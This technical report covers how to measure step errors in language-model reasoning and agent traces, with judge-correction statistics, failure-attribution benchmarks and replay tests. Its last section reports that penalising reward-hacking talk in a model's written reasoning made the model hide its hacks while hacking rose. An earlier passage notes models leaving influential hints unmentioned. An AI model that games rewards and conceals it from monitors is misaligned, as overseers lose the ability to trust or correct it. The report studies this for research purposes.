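This correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They count a verdict of "correct" as positive, so their sensitivity is this report's specificity, and vice versa. The correction requires the judge to do better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. Otherwise, its denominator is zero or negative.

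In the physics study, Claude Fable 5 flagged 0.350 of the traces, with a sensitivity of 0.726 and a specificity of 0.961. The corrected rate is

(0.350 + 0.961 − 1) / (0.726 + 0.961 − 1) = 0.311 / 0.687 ≈ 0.453

Yeadon and colleagues labelled 107 of the 237 traces (0.451) faulty. The corrected rate matches this figure, but that isn't evidence that the correction works, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity were calculated from the same traces. With those values, the correction returns the share of faulty traces among the 234 for which Fable 5 gave a usable verdict. To test the correction, one would need to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on one set of traces and apply them to another.

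Qwen3-32B flagged 0.646 of the traces, with a sensitivity of 0.676 and a specificity of 0.380. The corrected rate is 0.026/0.056 ≈ 0.46, which looks just as good. But the estimate would have been 0.11 if the flagged rate had been 0.02 lower, a difference of about five traces, and 0.82 if it had been 0.02 higher. Dividing by 0.056 multiplies any error in the flagged rate by about 18.

Low error rates cause a similar problem even with a good judge. Suppose 2% of steps are wrong, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The judge will flag 6.5% of steps, more than three times the true rate, because most of its flags are false alarms. The correction brings this back to 2%. But if the correction assumes a specificity of 0.95 and the specificity on the new traces is really 0.94, the estimate will be 3.3%. If it is really 0.96, the estimate will be 0.7%. Measuring a step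 error rate this low therefore requires a very precise estimate of specificity.

### When new errors are harder to spot

The correction assumes that the judge is as good on the new traces as on those used to test it. This assumption often fails when the new traces come from a stronger model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions without a reference answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The stronger models made fewer obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, and more often reasoned consistently from an early mistake.

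Suppose 30% of Qwen3-32B's solutions are wrong, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.17 and a specificity of 0.95. The judge will flag 8.6% of all the solutions. A researcher who corrects this figure using the sensitivity of 0.68 measured on the weaker model will estimate an error rate of 5.7%. That is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure, and only about a fifth of the stronger model's true error rate.

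The same mistake can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared set of judge figures put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Measuring J separately for each model would have given a warning but not solved the problem, because correcting each model separately gave an interval from about −64 to +53 points.

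### Combining human and automatic labels

Human labels on a small random sample of the same traces can correct the judge's estimated error rate without assuming anything about its sensitivity elsewhere. Suppose a judge flags 30% of 5,000 traces. People read a random 200 of them and find 40% faulty, while the judge flags 28% of those 200. The judge's rate was 12 points too low on the sample, so adding 12 points to its overall rate gives an estimate of 42%.

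This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and decides how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all traces − judge's rate on the human sample)

This gives the 42% above when λ = 1 and 40% when λ = 0, which ignores the judge. When the sample is small compared with the whole collection, Fiedler gives the best λ as approximately t(1 − t)J / [p(1 − p)], where p is the flagged rate. The physics figures give λ ≈ 0.75 for Fable 5 and 0.06 for Qwen3-32B. With Fable 5's verdicts, each human label would be as informative as about two labels used alone. Qwen3-32B's verdicts would add almost nothing but do little harm.

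In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly found that Gemma was ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 that excluded the true lead of 4.8 points. PPI++ also needs new human labels for every model, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old ones. Lee and colleagues show that this correction remains valid when the share of faulty items changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

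Human labels sometimes give a more precise error rate on their own than when they are used to correct a judge's rate. Lee and colleagues compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with the human rate from the same number of randomly chosen items. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to be more precise, even when half of the items are faulty. By their formula, the threshold rises to 0.93 when 10% are faulty and 0.98 when 2% are. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier set.

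### Uncertainty intervals

An interval for a corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity as well as in the flagged rate. Lee and colleagues use an approximate variance, which in this report's terms is

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + t² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of new traces, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and faulty traces used to test the judge. If Fable 5 flags 35% of 1,000 new traces and its physics figures still apply, the corrected rate is 45%, with a 95% margin of about 7.5 points either way. Judging an unlimited number of new traces would reduce the margin only to about 6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the test of the judge. For Qwen3-32B, the interval would cover every rate from 0 to 100%.

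This formula treats the traces as independent, but traces that answer the same question may succeed or fail together. Yeadon and colleagues had three traces for each of 79 questions. If the traces were independent, a faulty-trace rate of 45% would have a margin of about 6 points. If all three traces for a question always had the same result, there would effectively be only 79 observations, and the margin would be 11 points.

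They handled this with a bootstrap that resamples whole questions:

1. Draw 79 questions at random from the original 79, allowing repeats.
2. Include all three traces each time a question appears.
3. Recompute the rate.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The same method works for step error rates because it keeps the steps of each trace together. Treating the 1,860 steps in Pandit and colleagues' proofs as independent would give a margin of error of 2 points on the 42%, which is too narrow because the proofs cover only 80 problems.

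The same procedure can account for uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge which of 65,704 pairs of criticisms of scientific papers made similar points. In a labelled sample, the judge had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Each of 10,000 repetitions resampled whole papers, drew a new sensitivity and specificity consistent with those counts, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. The resulting intervals still assume that the judge is equally accurate on all the pairs, and resampling can't show whether it does worse outside the labelled sample.

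### Comparing models that write traces of different lengths

Suppose model A writes 10 steps per problem and gets 3% of them wrong, while model B writes 30 and gets 1.5% wrong. B has half the step error rate, but if errors are independent, 36% of its traces contain at least one error, compared with 26% of A's. B may also write shorter steps, which lowers the step error rate without changing the share of traces that contain an error.

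The ranking can change in real data too. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) used a program to recheck the arithmetic models showed in their solutions to engineering problems. The last column below converts the share of right answers with at least one flagged calculation into a rough error rate per calculation, assuming that errors are independent and equally likely in every calculation.

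| Model | Right answers with a flagged calculation | Calculations checked per response | Implied rate per calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 23.2% | 10.2 | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.7% | 3.8 | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.3% | 5.3 | 2.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.8% | 5.7 | 0.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.7% | 2.8 | 0.3% |

Qwen3-235B has the most right answers with a flagged calculation, mainly because it shows the most calculations. Per calculation, it does slightly better than Claude Sonnet 5 and clearly better than gpt-oss-20b. Showing fewer calculations doesn't explain the low rates of the last two models, since GLM-5.3 shows more than Claude Sonnet 5. The per-calculation rates are rough because the number of calculations is averaged over all responses, including those with wrong answers.

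Comparing only traces of equal length would also be unfair. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long trace may result from errors as well as cause them. If a model usually writes short traces, selecting its long ones could therefore select the problems it struggled with.

It is better to give both models the same questions, divide their traces by the same rule, and compare the share of faulty traces and the average number of mistakes per solution. The step error rate can then show whether a difference comes from more mistakes per step or from more steps. To calculate the interval, each bootstrap sample should keep both models' traces for a question together and compute the difference between the models.

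Judges can also be less accurate on longer traces. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test set for judges of tool-using systems, the judges' accuracy on the longest quarter of traces was 4 to 13 points lower for single steps and 11 to 22 points lower for finding the first error. If one model writes much longer traces than another, correcting its error rate requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity measured on traces of that length.

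## Finding the faulty step in an agent's record of actions

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching a database, running a command or sending an email. Its record contains its reasoning, its tool calls and their results, which makes it harder to mark each step as right or wrong. An action can be sensible when the agent takes it and turn out badly because of something the agent could not have known. Actions also change the world, so a mistake such as cancelling the wrong order can do damage that the agent cannot repair just by correcting its reasoning. Sometimes the agent undoes a bad action, and the run succeeds even though one of its steps was wrong.

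*UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) avoids hindsight by judging each action only on what was available beforehand: the screen, the task, the agent's reasoning and the action it intended. It labels each action correct, exploratory, ineffective or incorrect. The exploratory label covers reasonable attempts, such as opening an unfamiliar menu, by an agent that says it is unsure, so an unsuccessful guess is not automatically an error. Similarly, for failed runs, the prompt in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells the judge to prefer the first step where the agent went wrong despite having enough information to proceed correctly.

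### The decisive error

In a failed run, researchers usually look for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. It can come later than the first false step. Suppose a shop's agent has to refund Ana for a late parcel, and the shop's 2026 policy pays back 10% of the price when a parcel is more than three days late. The agent's record reads:

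1. It looks up the order: 80 euros, promised for 3 March, delivered on 9 March.
2. It writes, "The parcel was five days late."
3. It searches for the refund policy and finds two documents, one for 2025 and one for 2026.
4. It opens the 2025 document, which offers 5% for parcels more than three days late.
5. It refunds 4 euros.
6. It emails Ana and closes the case.

The first false step is step 2, which says the parcel was five days late when it was six. Correcting it would not change the outcome, since both numbers are more than three. The decisive error is step 4. If the agent had opened the 2026 document at that step, it would have refunded the right amount, 8 euros. Opening the document at step 1 would also have led to the right refund, but step 1 contains no mistake to correct.

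Small changes to the example change the answer. If the search had found only the 2025 document, opening it would have been reasonable. If the agent had noticed the newer policy later and paid another 4 euros, the run would have succeeded and there would be no decisive error, although steps 2 and 4 would still be wrong.

The definition works badly when two mistakes are each enough to cause failure. Suppose both policies pay only for parcels more than five days late, so the agent refuses the refund at step 5. Correcting step 2 alone gives Ana 4 euros, and correcting step 4 alone gives her nothing. The earliest single correction that works is to pay 8 euros at step 5, so the refusal now counts as the decisive error, even though it followed correctly from what the agent had written.

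Records often contain several errors. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) marked 841 errors in 148 records. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined 143 of those records and found that 81% had errors marked in more than one place.

### Bad inferences and other failures

Only some of an agent's mistakes are errors of reasoning. Step 2 is a bad inference because the agent had both dates and miscounted. Step 4 left it without information it needed. If it had read the price as 8 euros, it would have misread a tool's output, and a refund correctly calculated from that price would be a valid step from a false premise. If the payment system had timed out at step 5, the action would have failed without any fault in the reasoning. The agent would make a mistake of its own only if it then told Ana the money was on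 its way.

Deshpande and colleagues sort errors into categories that include misinterpreted tool output, poor information retrieval, failures of planning, and system errors such as timeouts and rate limits. Of the 841 errors in their dataset, 353 (42%) were faulty formatting or failures to follow instructions, while system errors were rare. The team also added constraints to the software tasks, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors. The number of errors per record in this dataset is therefore a poor measure of how often agents reason badly.

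### Datasets and scores

The best-known dataset for this task is *Who&When* (2025), in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in failed runs by teams of agents. Several later datasets have tried to make the labels more reliable. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) supplies complete records and systems that other researchers can rerun. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly and then plants one error, so its designers know where the fault is, though planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses no labels and tests whether a proposed correction makes the agent succeed.

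| Dataset | Records | What fixes the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 failed runs | Human labels |
| TRAIL | 148 runs of web research and software repair | Human labels for every error, with its kind and impact |
| Seeing the Whole Elephant | 380 runs by three agent systems, 220 of them failed | Labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 failed runs based on 26 benchmarks | The place where the designers planted the error |
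| ReplayRCA | 62 failed runs in a simulated shop's back office | The result of rerunning the agent with a correction |

In Who&When's original tests, models found the exact step in 25.5% of runs in one part of the dataset and 8.8% in the other. Newer models do better. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the 126 runs by agent teams that an algorithm had assembled. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45% of them, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in 45% to 50% over repeated tests. Choosing at random would be right in 12%. With so few runs, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so these scores don't show which model is best. For the 58 runs by hand-designed teams, the best published result that Naagarajan and Streif list is 28%.

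Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model on TRAIL in 2025. It correctly identified both the location and the type of error 18% of the time for web research and 5% of the time for software repair. Length was part of the difficulty, since the software records averaged more than 600,000 tokens and some of the models could not process a whole record.

People can agree closely on what kind of failure occurred. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, which covers software tasks, human annotators reached a kappa of 0.93. The best automatic judge, which could run code and tests, agreed with them at 0.83. Agreement on the exact step is a stricter test, and the physics annotators described earlier reached only 43% agreement on much shorter texts.

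### When the last step is usually the answer

A high score can also come from a regularity in the labels. Naagarajan and Streif built a collection of failed customer-service runs and tried always naming the last step as the faulty one. On three parts of the collection, this was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of runs, and every model they tested did worse.

The reason is how they label the decisive step, which they define as the one that puts the goal out of reach. To find it, they check after each change the agent makes to the database whether the correct actions would still produce the right result. (In Ana's case, this would pick the refund at step 5, because opening a document doesn't change the database.) Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%, had such a step. In most of the others, the agent stopped while the task was still possible, and by convention they labeled the point where it stopped.

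Mistral-Small-24B matched the labels in 41% of runs on one part and 5% on another. When the researchers gave it the marking convention, those rates rose to 85% and 31%, so much of its apparent failure came from using a different convention.

The share of failures with a verifiable decisive step varied widely by agent and task, from none for one agent handling airline bookings to 87% for GPT-4.1 on telecom support. Choosing a step by its position alone also doesn't work well on every benchmark. On Who&When, the best such rule scores only 16%, so current scores of about 50% reflect some ability to read the record.

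### Testing a diagnosis by replay

A record can show that a mistake came before a failure, but not that it caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a causal claim needs an experiment, in which the researcher returns the agent to an earlier point, changes only what the explanation blames, and lets it continue. Canale and Soulis score diagnoses in this way:

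1. Give a model the record of a failed run and ask it for one step and one replacement action.
2. Repeat the recorded actions up to that step, checking that every tool result is identical to the original.
3. Carry out the replacement and let the same agent finish the task, five times.
4. Do the same with the agent's original action, again five times, as a placebo.
5. Subtract the placebo's success rate from the success rate with the replacement.

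An agent's choices vary from run to run, so it may succeed on a second attempt without any help. Without the placebo, a diagnosis would get credit for these recoveries. When Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs at random steps with the original action, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

One run failed because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 models tested proposed a new email at step 43 that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the placebo, a gain of 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, while three of the five placebo runs did, for a score of −60. The placebo probably succeeded more often at step 42 than at step 43 because the agent then wrote a new email, whereas a restart at step 43 sent the faulty one again.

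Five runs with each action are too few to settle a single diagnosis. If the agent's true success rate is 30% with either action, the difference between two sets of five runs has a standard error of 29 points. Averaging over 62 failures reduces that to about 4 points. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised success by 51 points and the worst, Claude Haiku 5.5, by 32, but no two models differed reliably after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku gained 15 points when the researchers raised its setting.

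A successful repair doesn't prove that the replaced step was wrong, as the example of opening the 2026 policy at step 1 shows. Finding the step that others would identify as faulty and repairing the run are partly different skills. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about where a run had gone wrong but ranked eighth for repairs. Missing information also seems to have been a common problem in these runs, since in 419 of the 792 usable diagnoses the proposed fix was for the agent to read something it had skipped.

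Replay also requires restoring the agent's environment exactly, which is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored several copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the random-number sequence that decided which calls would fail, and adding it removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final result, but a fixed program chose the actions, so the effect on a real agent is unknown.

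The model may choose differently even when its environment is restored perfectly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore resamples a step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

### Judging actions before the agent takes them

Finding a bad action is more useful before it does any harm. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) had a small agent propose eight actions at every step of command-line tasks and a judge choose one to carry out. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the agent's success rate rose from 50% to 68% without any change to the agent.

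Much of that gain depended on having a stronger model as the judge. When the small model judged its own proposals, success rose to 51% if it saw all eight at once and to 55% if it compared them in pairs. Training the small model on the stronger model's comparisons raised success to 57%. The percentages are consistent with 294 runs, so the last improvement amounts to seven more successes. Another model classified the trained judge's mistakes, and two-thirds of the clear ones concerned what a command would do or whether it could run. The experiment supports comparing actions before choosing one, but it doesn't measure how accurately the judges recognised wrong actions, because nobody had labelled the actions.

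In a second test by Canale and Soulis, a supervisor could replace one action per run, just before an irreversible step, without knowing how the run would end. On the 62 runs heading for failure, five supervisors raised the success rate by 31 to 46 points over the placebo. They also intervened in 1 to 8 of the 25 runs heading for success, with almost no effect on the results. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45 points when it diagnosed the failures afterwards but only 31 as a live supervisor. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

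Another approach is to let the agent finish several runs and pick the best. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5.5's success on a different set of command-line tasks from 83.1% to 86.5% by choosing among five complete runs. This needs several copies of the environment, and it can't help when the first run has already done something irreversible, such as sending money. Comparing single actions needs only one copy, but the comparisons must be repeated at every step. Eight proposals make 28 pairs, and in Kang and colleagues' tests the judge generated about 126,000 tokens per run when comparing pairs, against about 600 when it saw all eight together. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tries to reduce this computation for programming agents by deciding at each step whether a comparison is worth making.

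## How often right answers rest on wrong steps

A written solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step, just as an agent's run can succeed despite a bad action. Among written solutions with right answers, estimates of the share containing a wrong step range from under 1% to over 90%. The studies used different problems, models and marking rules, and the differences in marking rules account for much of that range.

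### The measured shares

For *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve open Qwen and Llama models, keeping equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. Their experts found an error in 7 of the 200 solutions with right answers to grade-school problems, or 3.5%. Each of the other three problem sets had 500 solutions with right answers, and the share containing an error was 18.8% for competition problems from the MATH dataset, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, another Olympiad-level set.

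Yeadon and colleagues found a lower rate among newer models on expert-level physics questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together gave 154 right answers, and 24 of these (16%) came with a false step. Only two of the 24 errors were load-bearing, meaning that they made the written argument for the answer fail. Those two cases are 1.3% of the right answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 4.6% if the traces are independent.

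Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report the highest figures in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. They tested 29 models on IneqMath, a set of 200 new Olympiad-level problems. Each problem asks for the best constant in an inequality or for the relation between two expressions. A solution passes only if its answer is right and four automatic judges accept its reasoning. The judges check for general claims based on a few examples, skipped or unsupported steps, rounded numbers where the argument needs exact ones, and miscalculations. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

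| Model | Right answer | Right answer and accepted reasoning | Right answers with rejected reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% | 85% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

Of these five models, o3 had the fewest correct final answers but the most solutions that passed every test.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of right answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions covered school mathematics, science and general knowledge. Three language models scored each reasoning step as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong), and a trace counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. A trace could therefore contain a wrong step without counting as flawed. If all other steps were correct,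 one wrong step would make a four-step trace flawed, with an average of 0.75, but not a five-step trace, which would average exactly 0.8.

### Why the figures differ

Harder problems seem to produce more hidden errors. The *PROCESSBENCH* experts used the same rules for all four sets, and every model had higher rates of hidden errors on the harder ones. Longer solutions explain only a little of the increase. If errors were independent, finding them in 3.5% of solutions with about five steps would imply an error rate of 0.7% per step, while finding them in 51.8% of solutions with about eight steps would imply 8.7%.

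Part of the increase may come from looking only at right answers. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems by sound reasoning and gets a tenth of the rest right by luck. It will answer 91% correctly, and about 1% of its right answers will be lucky. Now suppose it solves 10% of hard problems by sound reasoning and again gets a tenth of the rest right by luck. It will answer 19% correctly, and nearly half of its right answers will be lucky.

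This would also mean that stronger models give fewer right answers that rest on wrong steps on the same problems. Zheng and colleagues found that no model had a notably higher rate of such answers than the others. But each set included only about 40 right answers from each model, so the researchers could have detected only large differences.

On problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the experts in *PROCESSBENCH* found errors behind 3.5% of right answers, while Advani's method found flawed reasoning behind 44% to 63%, depending on the model. Difficulty can't explain the gap, because both studies drew on the same collection. A difference in the models' ability is also unlikely to explain so large a gap, because *PROCESSBENCH* also included small open models.

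The automatic scoring is a more likely cause. A four-step trace counts as flawed if two steps are partly flawed, even if neither contains a definite mistake. Advani reports a kappa of 0.657 on 500 steps, but this measures how well the three judges agreed, and judges can share the same unwarranted objections. Without expert labels for the same traces, the 50% to 69% is the rate at which these judges found fault, which could be much higher than the rate of real errors.

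Judge error explains less of the IneqMath result, because the least reliable judge rejected few solutions. That judge, which checked for miscalculations, agreed with human labels on 71% of a development set and rejected 7% of solutions on average. The judge for logical gaps agreed with the labels 96% of the time and rejected 85% of solutions. The judge for conclusions drawn from examples agreed 91% of the time and rejected 60%.

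Those two judges apply a strict rule on justification. Suppose a solution tests a + b ≥ 2√(ab) on a few pairs of positive numbers and concludes that it always holds. The conclusion is true, but Sheng and colleagues would reject the argument. It would probably pass under the physics study's more lenient rule. The stricter rule is reasonable for IneqMath because the prompt asked for rigorous steps, but a 92% rate under that rule and a 16% rate under the physics rule measure different things.

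Automatic checks can also underestimate the share of right answers that rest on wrong steps. The arithmetic check used by Gull and colleagues flagged under 1% of right answers for some models. An expert reviewed 189 of its flags and confirmed 171 as real errors. But when experts labelled every step in a separate set of 300 responses, the arithmetic check and a language-model judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps in responses with right answers. The true share is therefore probably higher than the flagged share.

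### How a right answer survives a wrong step

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to get final answers right, then sorted the faults in its solutions that reached the right answer. A solution can contain more than one kind of fault.

| Kind of fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
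| Numerical coincidence | Reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes | 22 |
| Rule based on a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct value after steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

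Of the 131 faults, 73 are unchecked conditions, rules based on a few cases, or unproved assumptions. In many of these, every statement may be true and the argument may only lack support, so the physics study's rule would not count them.

Most of that study's 24 errors were therefore of other kinds. Eight were in abandoned lines of reasoning or were later corrected. In one trace about quantum channels, for example, the model gave the Choi rank as 1, then calculated several steps later that it was d and used the correct value. Seven errors were in side remarks, such as an incorrect description of a wave's phase when the question asked only for its amplitude.

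Seven more were numerical or algebraic errors that did not affect the requested result. One trace had the same wrong factor in both halves of a calculation. The factor could only be 1 or −1, so multiplying the two halves removed it.

The two errors that the final answers depended on led to right answers by luck. One occurred on a question about the effects of adding a mute to a violin's bridge, including whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. The trace gave the answer "down" on the grounds that the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

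The other question asked how many eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a physical system, lie below 14. The trace treated two of them as equal, but they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was right, but with a limit of 11.8 the assumption would have put both on the same side and given a wrong count.

A final answer can be marked right despite a small calculation error because the marking allows some tolerance. Of the 178 wrong steps that Gull and colleagues' experts found in solutions with right answers, 175 were calculation errors. In one example of such an error, a calculation gives 0.95300 instead of 0.95263. That is a difference of about 0.04%, and the benchmark accepts final answers within 0.2%.

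Errors can also cancel in a way that casts doubt on the whole calculation. In an example from Advani, a model has to find 15% of 80. It multiplies by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then writes 80 × 0.2 = 12. The answer is right, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the second mistake undoes the first. This would be a strange coincidence unless the model found the answer some other way.

### Miracle Steps and recalled answers

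Mang and colleagues tested whether Miracle Steps come from such a route. They made the model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the problem set. They included it for 83% of the problems where the model had written a Miracle Step, compared with 63% of those where its solution had other faults.

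They argue that memory of the training data probably contributes. The problems were too hard for the model to solve reliably even when it wrote out its steps, and answers such as formulas or integers from 0 to 999 are hard to guess. But they call the link to memorisation correlational. The gap between 83% and 63% is also uncertain. If the comparison rests on the 21 Miracle Steps and 110 other faults in the table, its margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

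With 64 attempts, a model can also make informed guesses. One problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 2024 have a certain property, and the correct answer is 809, about two-fifths of them. The model's candidates included 1012, 675 and 506, which are about a half, a third and a quarter of 2024. A model that recognises this type of problem could try simple fractions of 2024 without remembering the answer.

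Either explanation would make the written derivation a poor guide to how the model found the answer. Rewarding only final answers reinforces these shortcuts, and repeated attempts give them more chances to produce a right answer. On a set of competition problems, the model got at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts on about 58% of the problems. An automatic judge accepted the reasoning behind at least one right answer on only 27% of the problems.

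Stronger models made similar errors on some of 32 problems chosen because the small model had answered them correctly only through faulty reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was faulty in 4 of 29 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4's in 11 of 26 and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. The problem therefore isn't confined to small models, but these rates would probably be lower on ordinary problems.

Mang and colleagues then trained the small model with a reward for sound reasoning as well as right answers. In their tests, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. They attribute the rise to longer, more detailed solutions, which leave more room for harmless errors. Counting both kinds together would hide much of the improvement.

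### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Readers can see a Miracle Step because the derivation breaks down. A model could also take a shortcut to the answer and write a sound derivation around it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the ongoing dispute over whether traces like these amount to reasoning, but researchers can test whether changing a trace's text changes the answer.

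Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took traces that had reached the right answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

Only the mathematics traces had their numbers or operations changed, so Jia and Mu also tested the missing combinations of task and alteration. Altered claims in grade-school solutions led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in harder arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Task difficulty evidently mattered much more than the kind of alteration.

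The paper concludes that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the model could still read the question and the earlier steps. It may have noticed the wrong number in the altered step and recalculated without mentioning it. The labels can't rule this out, because the share of recoveries that a judge labelled as ignoring the altered step ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the wording of the judge's prompt.

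The results seem to conflict with *PROCESSBENCH*, where hidden errors were more common on hard problems. If a mistake is more likely to make the final answer wrong on a hard problem, a smaller share of mistakes should occur in solutions with right answers. But mistakes can be so much more common on hard problems that the total number of hidden errors is still higher. Many of the natural faults are also missing justifications, which affect later steps less than a false number would.

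Other tests change the text in different ways:

- *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) shifts the numbers in one sentence by 1 to 3 and measures how much the model's confidence changes. A small change suggests that the sentence contributed little.
- *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) includes a test that keeps the correct equation but adds a false one, attributed to the author of the problem. This tests whether the model defers to a supposed authority.
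- *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) starts the model's reasoning with a step that contains one subtle error, to see whether the model recovers.

Researchers can also look for influences that the trace leaves out by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the model changes its answer to match. If it does, the hint affected the answer, whatever reasons the trace gives. In 2025 tests that Jia and Mu cite, reasoning models often mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. A trace that omits the hint can still consist entirely of valid steps, so its step error rate can be zero even when the hint changed the answer.

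### When training changes what the model writes

Training can make a trace less informative without improving the model's behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case involving reward hacking, in which a model uses a shortcut to get a high score instead of doing the task as intended. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for such shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning.

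*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

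The 61% fall was in how often the terms appeared, not in the number of hacks. If hacks rose by 26%, as signs of hacking did, the number of openly discussed hacks fell by only about 10%, and the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

Training against a step judge could have a similar effect, though a reward hack isn't the same as an invalid step and Google did not measure step errors. A model could learn to omit a doubtful inference, or replace it with a plausible assertion, while still using the same shortcut. Its step error rate would then fall if the rules do not count omissions.

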